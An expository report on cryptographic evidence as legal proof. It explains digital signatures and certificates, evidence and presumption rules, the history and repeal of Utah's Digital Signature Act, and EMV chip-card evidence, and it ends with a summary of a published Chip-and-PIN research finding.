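# Cryptographic evidence as legal proof of compliance, from digital signatures to AI assurance

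## What a cryptographic check shows and what legal proof requires

Cryptographic evidence is digital data with a mathematical way to check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. An electronically signed contract is a familiar example. Some lorries also sign their driving records, some cash registers sign their receipts, and some processors can issue signed reports on the software they are running. Firms offer such data to courts, customers and public authorities to show that they did what a law or contract required.

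Since 1995, when Utah's Digital Signature Act became law, legislatures and courts have given legal effect to several cryptographic techniques. Usually this has meant only that a court may consider the data, or must accept some narrow fact until the other side shows otherwise. The data is rarely conclusive proof. Developers of AI systems now make AI assurance claims, which are statements, offered with evidence, that an AI system has a property or went through a process. Outsiders often have no good way to check these claims. Cryptography might help, but "signature", "certificate", "authentication" and "proof" mean different things in a security standard and in a courtroom.

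### One message from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice emails Bob an order for 50 chairs. The message may pass through dozens of computers with different owners on the way, as *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996), an early critique of the Utah act, notes. Bob wants to know that the order came from Alice and that nobody changed 50 to 500.

Alice's software first computes a hash value, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the file. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint is 256 bits long whether the file is one line or a feature film, and adding a single zero to the order produces a completely different value. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal agencies, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output.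 Files that share a hash value must exist, because there are endlessly many possible files and only 2<sup>256</sup> values, so the protection depends on there being no practical way to find a pair.

Alice also has a pair of keys, which are simply large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. A digital signature is a value that she makes with the private key and that anyone can check with the public one. RSA, the oldest of the three methods in the current NIST standard, shows how that is possible. Alice picks two prime numbers p and q and multiplies them to get n. Her public key is n together with a number e, and her private key is n together with a number d. She chooses e and d so that their product leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p−1)(q−1). If h is the hash value of her order, the signature s is

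s = h<sup>d</sup> mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Bob checks it by computing s<sup>e</sup> mod n, which brings back h.

In an example with small numbers, p = 3 and q = 11, so n is 33. Alice can take e = 3 and d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Suppose the order hashes to 4. Alice computes 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. She sends the order with 16 as its signature. Bob hashes the order he received and gets 4. He then computes 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, matching the hash. If somebody had changed the order so that it hashed to 5, the two numbers would not match.

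Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and then work out d, so this small example is not secure. NIST requires an n of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers on existing machines. Real RSA signing also pads the hash value into a fixed format before the arithmetic. The other two approved methods, ECDSA and EdDSA, use different arithmetic, based on elliptic curves, but also sign with a private key and check with a public key.

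Digital signatures have limits that lawyers sometimes miss. Signing the order does not encrypt it, so anyone who intercepts it can read it. A failed check does not prove tampering. NIST warns that it shows only that this signature does not verify for this data under this key, not whether the data is correct. NIST also does not expect the three methods to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for records that must still serve as proof in thirty years. It issued its first quantum-resistant signature standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, in 2024.

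### Whose key it is

So far Bob knows only that the holder of a certain private key signed a certain order, not that the holder is Alice. A forger could generate a new key pair and post the public key in a directory under her name. The forger's signature would pass Bob's check, and he would discover the forgery when he billed the real Alice. NIST notes that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it.

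The usual remedy is a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the link between a public key and a named person or body. Biddle describes the procedure as people imagined it in 1996. Alice takes her public key to the authority on a floppy disk and shows identification. The authority gives her a certificate, a small file that contains her name and public key and carries the authority's digital signature. Bob checks that signature with the authority's public key. He then needs a reason to trust that key too, perhaps a certificate from a higher authority. The chain has to end at a root of trust, a key or organisation whose honesty and soundness the rest of the proof assumes without any support from the mathematics.

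For this reason NIST distinguishes "verification", the arithmetic, from "validation", the arithmetic plus a set of assurances. Before Bob treats the signature as valid, he needs assurance that Alice is who she claims to be, that her public key (and the curve parameters, where the method uses them) is mathematically sound, and that she possessed the private key when the signature was made. The last assurance matters because, if an authority certifies keys without checking possession, a cheat can get his own name attached to someone else's key and then claim that person's messages as his. If a third party generates the key pair for Alice, that party knows her private key, and everyone has to trust it not to sign as her.

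Keys also get stolen. If a thief takes Alice's laptop on Tuesday, she tells the certificate authority, which revokes her certificate by putting its serial number on a signed public list. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format that the internet uses for both certificates and these lists. A signature Alice made on Monday should remain valid, but the thief can sign a document on Wednesday with the laptop's clock set back to Monday. Only an outside record of the time, such as a trusted timestamp (a third party's signed statement that data with a given hash value existed at a given time), can distinguish the thief's signature from Alice's.

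Engineers call this result non-repudiation. Biddle first describes it as an assurance that Bob can prove unequivocally that nobody but Alice sent the message, but he withdraws much of that claim when he discusses the forger with the false directory entry. NIST's more careful wording, that the signatory cannot "easily" repudiate the signature, is the right one for legal purposes. In *What is a Signature?*, a study of English law, Reed (2000) finds that a legal signature has to provide evidence of who signed, that the person intended to sign, and that the person adopted the contents of the document. A matching key gives some evidence of the first but very little of the other two, because software can apply a private key while its owner is asleep.

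English courts faced a similar difficulty long before computers. In *Goodman v. J. Eban Ltd* a solicitor had "signed" a bill with a rubber stamp of the firm's name, and the client refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that the stamp was enough, because the solicitor had applied it intending to authenticate the bill as his own. Anyone can use a stamp, so the decision depended on evidence about the person who used it. Reed concludes that electronic signatures should be valid on the same basis, if the technology provides acceptable evidence of the three elements.

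### What a court asks of evidence

A court first decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. U.S. federal trials follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. Under these rules, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it. For example, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its probative value.

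Probative value is how much a piece of evidence changes the likelihood of a disputed fact. Lawyers rarely put numbers on it, but it can be thought of as a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the alleged fact is true divided by its probability if the fact is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no probative value. Any other ratio, even 1.1, gives it the "tendency" that the federal rule requires.

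Authentication is a separate and fairly low hurdle. The party offering an item has to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party claims. The hurdle can still be expensive. At the 2013 court-martial of the soldier Chelsea Manning, according to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), the judge would admit a web page from an internet archive only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify about it. Federal rules in force since December 2017 let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces an accurate result, or that a copy of a phone or disk matches the original, typically because the hash values agree. The other side gets notice and can object. (This "certification" is a human being's formal statement. It has nothing to do with the certificates that bind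 keys to names.)

Authentic evidence may still be false, and it may not show who produced it. In *United States v. Browne*, which the same article discusses, Facebook's records could confirm that messages had passed between certain accounts on certain dates, but not who had typed as "Billy Button". The prosecution proved that the defendant had, using his statement to the police, the testimony of victims who had met him, and a phone from his home. Private keys raise the same problem as accounts. Mason (2016), in *Electronic Signatures in Law*, makes a similar point about a bank card's PIN, which purports to show that the person at the keypad knew the number, although some attacks work without the right number.

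The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves the court in doubt. The European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence* explains that in German civil cases each party must prove the facts that favour it, and loses on any such fact that remains in doubt. The judge assesses all the evidence freely, with few fixed rules about how much weight to give each kind. Even a high probability is not enough, because the judge must be certain enough to have no doubt for practical purposes. An American civil court requires only that the fact be more likely than not, so a signed file could be sufficient proof there but not in Germany.

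A presumption changes who has to prove a fact. Under German sales law, if a defect appears within a year, the court presumes that the goods were already defective on delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. The buyer still has to prove the facts that trigger the presumption, here that the defect appeared within the year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called eIDAS, creates a similar presumption for electronic seals, which are in effect signatures for organisations. A qualified seal relies on a provider that the authorities have assessed, listed and supervised. If data carries such a seal, the court presumes that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct.

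The strength of a presumption depends on what the opponent must do to defeat it, which varies between legal systems. Under the default federal rule in the United States, the opponent only has to produce some evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of persuading the court stays with the party that already had it. A German statutory presumption is stronger because the opponent has to prove the opposite. German judges also draw inferences from ordinary experience, called factual assumptions, which an opponent can defeat with facts that cast serious doubt on whether events followed their typical course.

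### Proof before a regulator

Much compliance evidence goes to a supervisory authority and never reaches a judge. The Federal Rules of Evidence list the courts they bind, and administrative agencies are not among them. An agency may well follow evidence rules of its own, but its main protection against bad evidence is that it can obtain more.

In the European Union, the companies that issue qualified certificates and timestamps are called trust service providers. Before offering a qualified service, a provider must submit an outside assessor's report, get the supervisory authority's approval, and wait for that approval to appear on a public list. It must then pay for a new audit at least every 24 months. The authority can order another audit at any time, require the provider to fix a failing, and withdraw its status if it does not. The provider must also report any significant security breach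 within 24 hours of learning of it.

A court decides one past dispute, in which an opponent has every reason to challenge the evidence. A supervisor deals with the same firm for years, usually with no opponent present, and grants a status that it can withdraw. The supervisor is therefore better placed to test a whole system but worse placed to hear from the person the system harmed. Status from a regulator can also change the burden of proof in court, for or against the provider. Under eIDAS, a qualified provider's seals benefit from a legal presumption, but if the provider breaks its obligations and a customer suffers damage as a result, the court presumes that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The victim of an unqualified provider has to prove this.

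### A scale of legal effects

The effects that the law has given to technical evidence fall roughly into four grades.

| Effect | What the court or authority does | What the opponent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | May consider the item | Object on other grounds, such as authenticity, and attack its weight |
| Freely weighed | Gives the item whatever weight it finds convincing | Argue that the item proves little |
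| Rebuttably presumed true | Takes a stated fact as established for the time being | Produce contrary evidence or, in stricter systems, prove the opposite |
| Deemed compliant | Treats a legal requirement as met | Argue that the conditions for this treatment were absent |

The lowest grade is often only a non-discrimination rule. Under eIDAS, a court may not refuse an electronic signature or seal solely because it is electronic or because it is not qualified, but parties can still raise any other objection. Once the evidence is admitted, the court weighs it freely unless the law sets a further rule.

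"Deemed compliant" covers two legal devices. Under a presumption of conformity, a product that meets a recognised standard is taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A safe harbour protects from liability anyone who meets stated conditions. Some presumptions of conformity can also be rebutted, which blurs the boundary with the grade below. However, an ordinary rebuttable presumption concerns a fact, while these devices concern a legal duty.

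The EU's eIDAS regulation treats qualified seals and qualified signatures differently. A qualified seal creates a presumption about facts. A qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one, which settles a question of form, namely whether the document counts as signed. That does not by itself create a presumption that the named person signed it, and people often dispute handwritten signatures.

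Conclusive proof ranks above all four grades. American civil courts tell juries to accept a fact as conclusive only when it is beyond reasonable dispute, for example because it comes from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. A firm's own records fall far short of that standard.

The value of a legal effect also depends on which fact it applies to. A strong presumption about a trivial fact can be less useful than evidence about an important fact that the court weighs freely, as an ordinary log file illustrates.

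### A signed log entry

A firm has a legal duty to encrypt its backups. In April, a thief steals a backup disk containing customer records. A customer sues, the data protection authority opens an inquiry, and the firm produces a line from its server log that reads "backup completed, encrypted, 3 March, 14:00". The line carries a digital signature that verifies.

A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to a particular private key signed exactly these bytes, and that nobody without the key has altered them since. This rules out much outside tampering and accidental corruption. If a certificate authority has correctly checked who owns the key, it belongs to the firm.

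The signature does not establish who used the key. It could have been an administrator, an intruder on the server, or the firm's management in May, after the lawsuit arrived. Bob could rely on Alice's signature because he could use it as evidence against her. Here the firm is offering its own signature in its own favour, and a signature does not protect the reader from the signer. The "14:00" is only what the server's clock read or what somebody typed. A trusted timestamp from an independent provider would at least show that the line existed before the theft.

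The signature also does not show that the entry was true. Suppose the backup program writes "encrypted" after 99 of every 100 backups that it encrypted and after 1 of every 100 that it did not. The entry is then 99 times as probable if the encryption took place as if it did not, which is strong evidence. If a programmer instead made the program write "encrypted" whenever a job finishes, the ratio is 1 and the entry is no evidence of encryption, although the signature still verifies. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the program and then establish that it was the one running on 3 March. Remote attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which code it is running, addresses only the second step.

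A signed log entry also doesn't show whether other entries were deleted. The stolen disk may have held the 2 March backup, which failed to encrypt, and the firm may have deleted that entry. The federal rules let an opponent demand other parts of a record when fairness requires them, but this helps only if those parts still exist. Numbering the entries, or including the previous entry's hash value in each one, would expose a gap in the middle of the log, but not a second log that the firm never mentioned.

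In an American federal court, the firm would probably get the line admitted without much trouble. A technician certifies that the logging system produces an accurate result, the firm gives notice, and no witness has to appear if the customer does not contest the point. According to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time*, machine-generated output is not hearsay because no person made a statement, though a comment that an employee typed into the log could draw that objection. A German judge would weigh the line freely alongside the other evidence. If the firm had used a qualified seal, the court would presume that the data was intact and came from the firm. The customer could concede both points without weakening its case, because the dispute is about whether the disk was encrypted, which the presumption does not cover.

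For the firm to be deemed compliant, a statute or recognised standard would have to provide that such a log satisfies the duty to encrypt. The drafters of that rule would want conditions on who holds the key, who has tested the software and how the log accounts for every backup. The data protection authority may be less interested in the log than in the server. If its powers allow it, the authority can have the firm run a backup with an inspector present and check what is written to the disk.

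## The first digital-signature laws, 1995 to 2006

The Utah Digital Signature Act, which became law on 9 March 1995, was the first statute to set out when a court should trust a digitally signed file. The legislature rewrote much of it a year later. *Misplaced Priorities* describes the rewritten version in detail and criticizes its liability rules. The Act's drafters wanted strangers to be able to make contracts over the internet. This required someone reliable to check who held which key, so the state would license private firms to do it.

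### Licences, audits and a bond

A certificate authority could operate in Utah without a licence, but only signatures backed by a licensed authority received the Act's legal benefits. The Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, part of the state's Department of Commerce, granted and revoked the licences. It was also supposed to be the top-level authority that certified the others. The 1995 text reserved licences for Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and some public bodies, after one of the drafters warned of unscrupulous authorities. The 1996 amendments dropped this restriction.

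An applicant needed competent staff, a financial guarantee and a "trustworthy system", meaning hardware and software that were reasonably secure from intrusion, reasonably reliable and suited to the job. Before issuing a certificate, the authority had to confirm that the customer was the person named in it, that the certificate's contents were accurate, and that the customer rightfully held the private key. Neither the authority nor the customer could waive these checks.

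An accountant with expertise in computer security, or an accredited security professional, audited each licensed authority once a year. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) lists the four grades an auditor could award: full compliance, substantial compliance, partial compliance and noncompliance. "Substantial" meant that the failings in the audited sample were probably inconsequential, and "partial" meant that at least one important safeguard had failed or could not be demonstrated. The division published the grade, so anyone deciding whether to trust a certificate could look it up.

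The guarantee, which the Act called a "suitable guaranty", was a surety bond or an irrevocable letter of credit. A person who won damages against the authority could collect from the guaranty. In 1995 its size depended on the "recommended reliance limit", a dollar figure in each certificate above which the authority and the key holder advised others not to rely on it. The guaranty had to equal the largest single limit or 35 per cent of the sum of all the limits, whichever was greater. An authority with 1,000 certificates, each with a $10,000 limit, would have needed $3.5 million. A representative of the title and escrow business complained about the cost, and Alan Asay, the Act's principal drafter, acknowledged that the percentages were not based on any industry record, because none existed. The 1996 version let the division set the amount and exempted financial institutions.

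State officials expected an active market in certifying keys. In Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked*, George Danielson, who coordinated the programme, predicted that large national banks would charge high fees to certify keys for high-risk deals, and that a corner body shop would supply a "$250 key" for ordering from the Sears catalogue.

### What a Utah court had to presume

In a dispute over a digital signature, the Act required the court to presume four things:

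- a certificate that carried a licensed authority's signature, and that somebody had duly published or made available, came from that authority, and the key holder had accepted it;
- the information in a valid certificate that the authority had confirmed was accurate;
- a signature that verified against a valid certificate "is the digital signature of the subscriber listed in that certificate" (the subscriber is the key holder), was "affixed by the signer with the intention of signing the message", and reached a recipient who knew of no problem with the key;
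- a signature that an independent person had timestamped, using a trustworthy system, was older than the timestamp.

The third presumption mattered most because it made the court presume intention as well as identity, although a matching key is poor evidence of intention. The drafters had written "that subscriber" where the enacted text has "the signer". Biddle thinks, probably rightly, that the legislature meant nothing by this late change. Read alone, however, the enacted words require a court to presume only that whoever used the key meant to use it, which would also be true of a thief.

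Other provisions covered legal formalities. A signature backed by a licensed authority satisfied a legal requirement to sign if the signer had intended to sign and the recipient knew of no problem with the key. The document counted as written, and a copy was as valid as the original. The document also counted as "acknowledged", as if the signer had appeared before a notary, so a court could admit it without further proof that it was genuine. Signatures outside the licensing scheme could still be valid under ordinary law, but these provisions did not apply to them.

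According to the drafters' commentary, the Act's presumptions served "merely to allocate the burden of going forward", so a challenger had only to produce some contrary evidence. Biddle reads the Act as much harsher, because Utah courts required clear and convincing evidence to overturn an acknowledgment, and the Act treated every signature backed by a licensed certificate as acknowledged. A notary watches a person acknowledge a particular document, but a certificate authority typically saw its customer only once, and anyone holding the customer's key could then produce any number of acknowledged documents.

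### Susan's stolen key

Biddle tests the scheme on a hypothetical customer, Susan, who has a certificate from Cedric, a licensed authority, and keeps her private key on a floppy disk. Irving, a hacker, releases a virus that copies the key the next time she uses it. He signs a $10,000 electronic cheque on her account, pays it into an anonymous account in another state and disappears. In the drafters' version, Irving steals the disk from Susan's purse. It is easier to say how carefully a person should guard a purse than how carefully they should protect a computer from viruses.

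Susan had a duty to take reasonable care of her key. The Act set out Cedric's duties at length but gave almost no guidance on what reasonable care meant for her, so she could not know in advance whether failing to stop a virus was negligent. To escape the loss, she would have to find a lawyer who understood computers and prove both that she had not signed and that she had been careful. If she failed, she would lose the $10,000, and the Act set no ceiling on her liability for a larger theft. She may have had slightly more protection than Biddle allows, because a recipient who relied on a signature unreasonably bore the risk of forgery. Accepting a $10,000 cheque on a certificate with a $250 limit might have been hard to defend as reasonable, but the Act did not settle this, so Susan would have had to argue it in court.

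Cedric risked much less. If he had followed the Act's material requirements, he owed nothing for a forged signature. If he had failed to check a fact in the certificate, he owed only direct losses, up to the certificate's reliance limit. The worst case was that someone stole Cedric's own key and issued false certificates in anybody's name. The thief's victims could sue Cedric, but Biddle argues that any rational owner would run the business through a company with few assets beyond the guaranty. The guaranty would then limit in practice what all the victims together could recover, and Cedric would have less reason to spend money on guarding his key.

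The drafters explained both choices in their commentary. People cannot prevent others from forging their paper signatures, they wrote, but only the key holder can prevent the most likely cause of a forged digital signature, "by keeping the private key safe". Asay had at first recommended making key holders liable even without fault. The drafters also described uncertainty about legal risk as one of the main obstacles to becoming a certification authority.

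Biddle compares the Act with the rules for three older kinds of fraud.

| Situation | Who bears the loss | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Misused bank or credit card | The bank, apart from $50 in most cases | The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment or is otherwise liable |
| Forged signature certified by a notary | The notary, if negligent | Once the victim proves the forgery, the notary must prove reasonable care |
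| Hacked office telephone exchange | The exchange's owner, without limit | The owner is liable even if careful |
| Stolen key under the Utah Act | The key holder, without limit, if negligent | The key holder must disprove the signature and show reasonable care |

Payment card rules are the most generous model for key holders. Biddle argues that federal law on electronic fund transfers would have overridden the Utah Act in Susan's case and left her owing $50, though the American Bar Association's draft guidelines took the opposite view. She would have had no such protection if the stolen key had been used to sign a contract. However, Biddle does not think the card rules could be applied directly to digital signatures. Key holders who risked only $50 might be careless or even commit fraud themselves, and certificate authorities, unlike card issuers, do not earn a fee on each transaction that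 could cover losses.

The notary model divides the burden of proof more fairly, but it fits digital signatures poorly because a notary sees each document. The telephone model is closest to the Utah Act and was already notorious. AT&T had sued a non-profit clinic near the Mexican border over $82,000 of calls that hackers had made through the clinic's exchange. Owners of such exchanges complained that equipment makers and telephone companies could also prevent fraud but had little reason to try. Digital signatures raised the same problem. In September 1995, two graduate students at Berkeley found a flaw in the Netscape browser that let them decrypt its messages in seconds. Users could not have prevented this by keeping a floppy disk safe.

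Biddle proposed that an expert arbitrator divide each loss according to fault among the software maker, the authority, the repository that published the certificates and the key holder. A consumer's share might be capped at $500 for ordinary negligence and $5,000 for recklessness. If nobody was at fault, the recipient would pay, having chosen to rely on the message when they could have telephoned first. Compulsory insurance would replace the cap on the authority's liability. None of these proposals appears in the 1996 text of Utah's law.

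### The judge in the cryptographers' papers

The Utah presumptions owed much to the mathematicians' idea of non-repudiation. Blanchette (2006), in *The Digital Signature Dilemma*, traces it to a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography to the open literature. They wanted a digital replacement for the written contract, which required a message that anyone could check but that no one other than the sender, "even the recipient", could have produced. The inventors of RSA later wrote that the recipient could convince a "judge" that he had not forged the message.

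Their judge only has to decide whether Bob made the message up. A real judge also has to consider Irving, and may have to decide whether Susan, if she did sign, meant to be bound. In *Signature Stripping*, McCullagh, Caelli and Little (2001) use case law to establish what a signature is. In the leading Australian case, *R v. Moore, ex parte Myers*, the judge called a signature "only a mark". As with the English solicitor's rubber stamp, the mark is a signature if the person made or authorised it with the intention of being bound, and it can even be in pencil. An autograph for an admirer is not a signature in this sense, however distinctive the handwriting. The security of the mark matters little, because people seldom check a signature when they make a contract. They check it if there is a dispute, using witnesses, letters and any other surviving evidence.

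Non-repudiation therefore conflates a fact about keys with a conclusion about a person. The mathematics can establish that somebody used Susan's key, but it takes further evidence or a legal rule to conclude that she consented. Utah supplied the rule. Whether the rule was good depended on how often people other than the owner used private keys, and nobody had data on this in 1995.

McCullagh and colleagues also describe a weakness of digital signatures that ink signatures do not share. Ink is hard to remove from paper without leaving a trace, but a digital signature is a separate string of bits. Someone who intercepts an unencrypted document can delete the signer's signature, add his own, and pass on a file that verifies as his. McCullagh and colleagues propose sending such documents through a trusted third party, but concede that the problem is mainly theoretical as long as people are free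 to encrypt their messages.

Archivists also had doubts, because they have to convert old files to new formats before the old software disappears, and changing a single bit of a signed file makes its signature fail. Blanchette reports that the national archives of Canada, Australia and the United States were all ambivalent about preserving digitally signed records. He contrasts a "physical" idea of authenticity, in which the bits must be unchanged, with the archivists' "contextual" idea, in which a record is authentic because of where it came from and who has looked after it. Courts had long taken a similar contextual approach to paper.

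### Laws that named no technology

Utah's approach spread at first. By April 1996 at least nine other states had passed or were considering digital-signature laws, and five of them had worked from Utah's text. But the American Bar Association committee that had collaborated on the Act never issued the model law it had planned. One member told Biddle that a majority thought legislation like Utah's was "simply unnecessary". Critics also disliked writing one design into law, as Utah had done by endorsing the X.509 certificate format. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* notes that later statutes stopped naming X.509 but kept its rigid hierarchy of authorities.

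The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce for countries to adopt or adapt. Under the model law, nobody may deny legal effect to information solely because it is electronic. Its rule for signatures is based on what a signature is for. Where the law requires a signature, any method will do if it identifies the person, indicates approval of the content and is "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose", considering all the circumstances. An email might be enough to order 50 chairs but not to buy a house. Because the test is so flexible, nobody knows for certain in advance whether a method is reliable enough. Read literally, the test even lets a person who admits signing avoid being bound by arguing that the method was too unreliable.

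UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures added some certainty by setting conditions under which a signature is treated as reliable. The signing data must belong to the signer alone and be under the signer's sole control, and later changes to the signature must be detectable. If the signature is required in order to guarantee the document's integrity, later changes to the document must be detectable too. Digital signatures can meet these conditions, but the model law does not mention them by name, and a party can prove reliability in other ways or dispute it.

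In 1999, a national body of law commissioners in the United States drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) for the states to adopt. UETA went further towards the lawyers' idea. It defines an electronic signature as any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" connected with a record and adopted by a person "with the intent to sign", so a typed name is enough. Congress used the same definition in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000. E-SIGN displaces state rules that give "greater legal status or effect" to a specific technology, as Utah's presumptions did. Blanchette reports that 46 states had adopted UETA by December 2004.

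Utah adopted it in 2000, which greatly changed the position of someone like Susan. Under the Utah Code's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature* (2012), a signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which may be shown "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. The rule contains no presumption, so anyone who wanted to hold Susan to a contract would have to persuade the court that she had signed, and a matching key would be one piece of evidence. This answers most of Biddle's complaint, but only by removing the certainty that the Utah Act had promised recipients.

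The European Union combined both approaches in Directive 1999/93/EC. The directive defined a simple electronic signature about as broadly as UETA did and forbade courts to reject one merely for being electronic, but it did not fix the signature's evidential weight. It placed above this the "advanced" signature, which is uniquely linked to the signer, identifies the signer, is made by means under the signer's sole control and reveals any later change to the data. According to Blanchette, only cryptographic signatures met the last condition. Under Article 5, an advanced signature that was backed by a qualified certificate and made with a secure device met legal signature requirements as a handwritten one would, and was admissible as evidence. Article 5 did not create a presumption that the named person had signed. Blanchette therefore slightly overstates the rule in saying that Member States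 had to give advanced signatures the evidential value of handwritten ones. The directive's liability rule was close to Biddle's notary model, since a provider of qualified certificates had to pay for the damage its errors caused unless it proved that it had not been negligent.

The upper tier was also industrial policy. Blanchette writes that European regulators hoped to repeat the success of the GSM mobile telephone standard and start a market for signature products. In his judgment, the predicted markets for digital signatures had largely failed to appear by 2006.

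### Why Utah repealed its Act

The Utah market was slow from the beginning. The first licence went to Digital Signature Trust, a subsidiary of Zions First National Bank, in November 1997, more than two and a half years after the Act became law. American Banker's *Zions Unit Expands Offerings with Two Certification Deals* called the subsidiary the first licensed certification authority in the world. According to American Banker's *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID*, a private company in New York, Certco, supplied the root authority that certified Utah's licensees. Asay, who had drafted the Act, worked for Certco and then joined Digital Signature Trust. In 2000 the legislature made it optional, rather than mandatory, for the division to be a certificate authority.

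The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years and a day after the Act became law, and it took effect on 1 May. The official record contains little about the reasons. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* lists the sections to be struck out without explanation. Minutes published by the Utah Legislature (2006) show that a House committee heard the bill on 23 January, with an official from the Department of Commerce helping to present it, and approved it unanimously. The meeting lasted half an hour and also dealt with a bill on state publications.

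The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two explanations: the Act's commitment to one technology conflicted with UETA and E-SIGN, and public-key systems had not caught on in the state. The Act did conflict with both laws. E-SIGN may already have made the Act's presumptions unenforceable in many transactions, and UETA let people make valid electronic signatures without paying for a certificate. But the Act remained in force beside both laws for almost six years, which suggests that the conflict troubled very few people. The conflict also cannot explain the slow start before 2000.

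Low use is the better-supported explanation for the planned repeal of Utah's digital signature law. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005), a former chief information officer of Utah, called the repeal "not a bad thing since it's not being used". That leaves the question of why so few people used the law.

Biddle had predicted that consumers would stay away from a system that exposed them to unlimited liability. The outcome fits his prediction but does not confirm it, because digital signatures also disappointed in places with gentler rules, and few people in Utah probably ever read the liability provisions. Udell (2002) argues more simply in *Utah's PKI experiment* that online shops did not want to slow down their customers with another registration procedure, so they relied on the $50 cap on card liability and wrote off the fraud as a cost of doing business. On this account,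 liability mattered less through fear of Utah's rules than through the better deal that cards already offered buyers.

Cost and inconvenience also mattered. One state official told Government Technology that a simpler electronic signature would often be enough, without the expense of a public-key system. The lecture slides *T2b Signature Law* report that even the developers of S/MIME, a standard for signing email, decided not to sign messages on their own mailing list. They could recognise people they knew by what those people wrote, and a stranger's signature was irrelevant.

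Windley blamed a different cause. He wanted Utah itself to act as a certificate authority and issue a digital signature with every driving licence. People would then have avoided the separate registration that Udell's shops refused to impose. The idea was reasonable, but Utah never tried it, and it would not have given people more occasions to sign.

After the repeal, Utah's notaries and anyone else could still use digital signatures, and UETA's rule determined what those signatures proved. Banks, meanwhile, had been signing transactions cryptographically without asking customers to look after a key on a floppy disk.

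## Payment cards: certified security and disputed transactions

A chip card keeps its secret key inside the chip, so the owner only has to remember four digits, and the bank chooses everything else. Card payments produce two kinds of evidence. The first is a cryptogram, a short code that the chip computes for each payment with the secret key, which the bank can use if the customer later denies the payment. The second is a certificate that a merchant's or terminal maker's systems meet a security standard. A few American states have written that standard into their laws on stolen card data. Unlike a cryptogram, a certificate covers a whole firm or product and rests on an assessor's opinion rather than on mathematics.

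### What the chip records

Most chip cards follow EMV, a family of protocols named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa. In Britain, EMV is known as "Chip and PIN". *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) explains how a payment worked in a British shop.

When Alice inserts her card, the terminal reads the card number, expiry date and other details, along with her bank's digital signature over them. A chain of certificates links the bank's key to a root key already stored in the terminal. On the cheapest cards, the only kind UK banks issued before 2009, this signature never changed, so a criminal could copy it onto a counterfeit card. Better cards have their own private key and use it to sign a fresh random number each time.

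Alice then types her PIN. The terminal passes it to the chip, which compares it with the PIN in its memory and reports whether they match. A cash machine instead encrypts the PIN and sends it to the bank, which checks it.

Finally, the terminal gives the chip a description of the payment, T, which includes the amount, the currency, the date, a random number and a list of any checks that failed. The chip returns

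ATC, IAD, MAC<sub>K</sub>(T, ATC, IAD)

ATC is a counter that rises with every payment. IAD is the chip's report to the bank, which often includes whether the chip checked a PIN. The MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value computed from all this data with K, a secret key that the chip shares with the bank. The bank recomputes the MAC, checks that Alice has enough money and has not reported the card stolen, and sends an authenticated answer. The chip checks the answer and produces a second MAC, which the terminal stores in case of a dispute.

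If the MAC is correct, a device with Alice's key almost certainly processed a payment with these details. This is good evidence that the card was not counterfeit. A MAC is weaker evidence than a digital signature in one respect, because the bank has the same key and could have computed the MAC itself, so a court that relies on it has to trust how the bank handles its keys.

The code does not show who was holding the card. Mason classifies the PIN as an electronic signature and compares typing it to signing a cheque in front of a cashier. But an expert may be able to detect a forged signature, while a PIN is the same whether the cardholder or a thief enters it.

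### "Verified by PIN"

The chip's reply that the PIN is correct is not itself authenticated. Murdoch and colleagues exploited this by putting a small device between a genuine card and the terminal. Whatever digits they typed, the device sent the terminal the "PIN correct" reply and never passed the digits to the chip. The terminal therefore recorded no failure, and the chip, having received no PIN, proceeded as it would for a customer who signs on paper. All the cryptographic checks passed, and the receipt read "Verified by PIN". The attack worked with several cards at live terminals.

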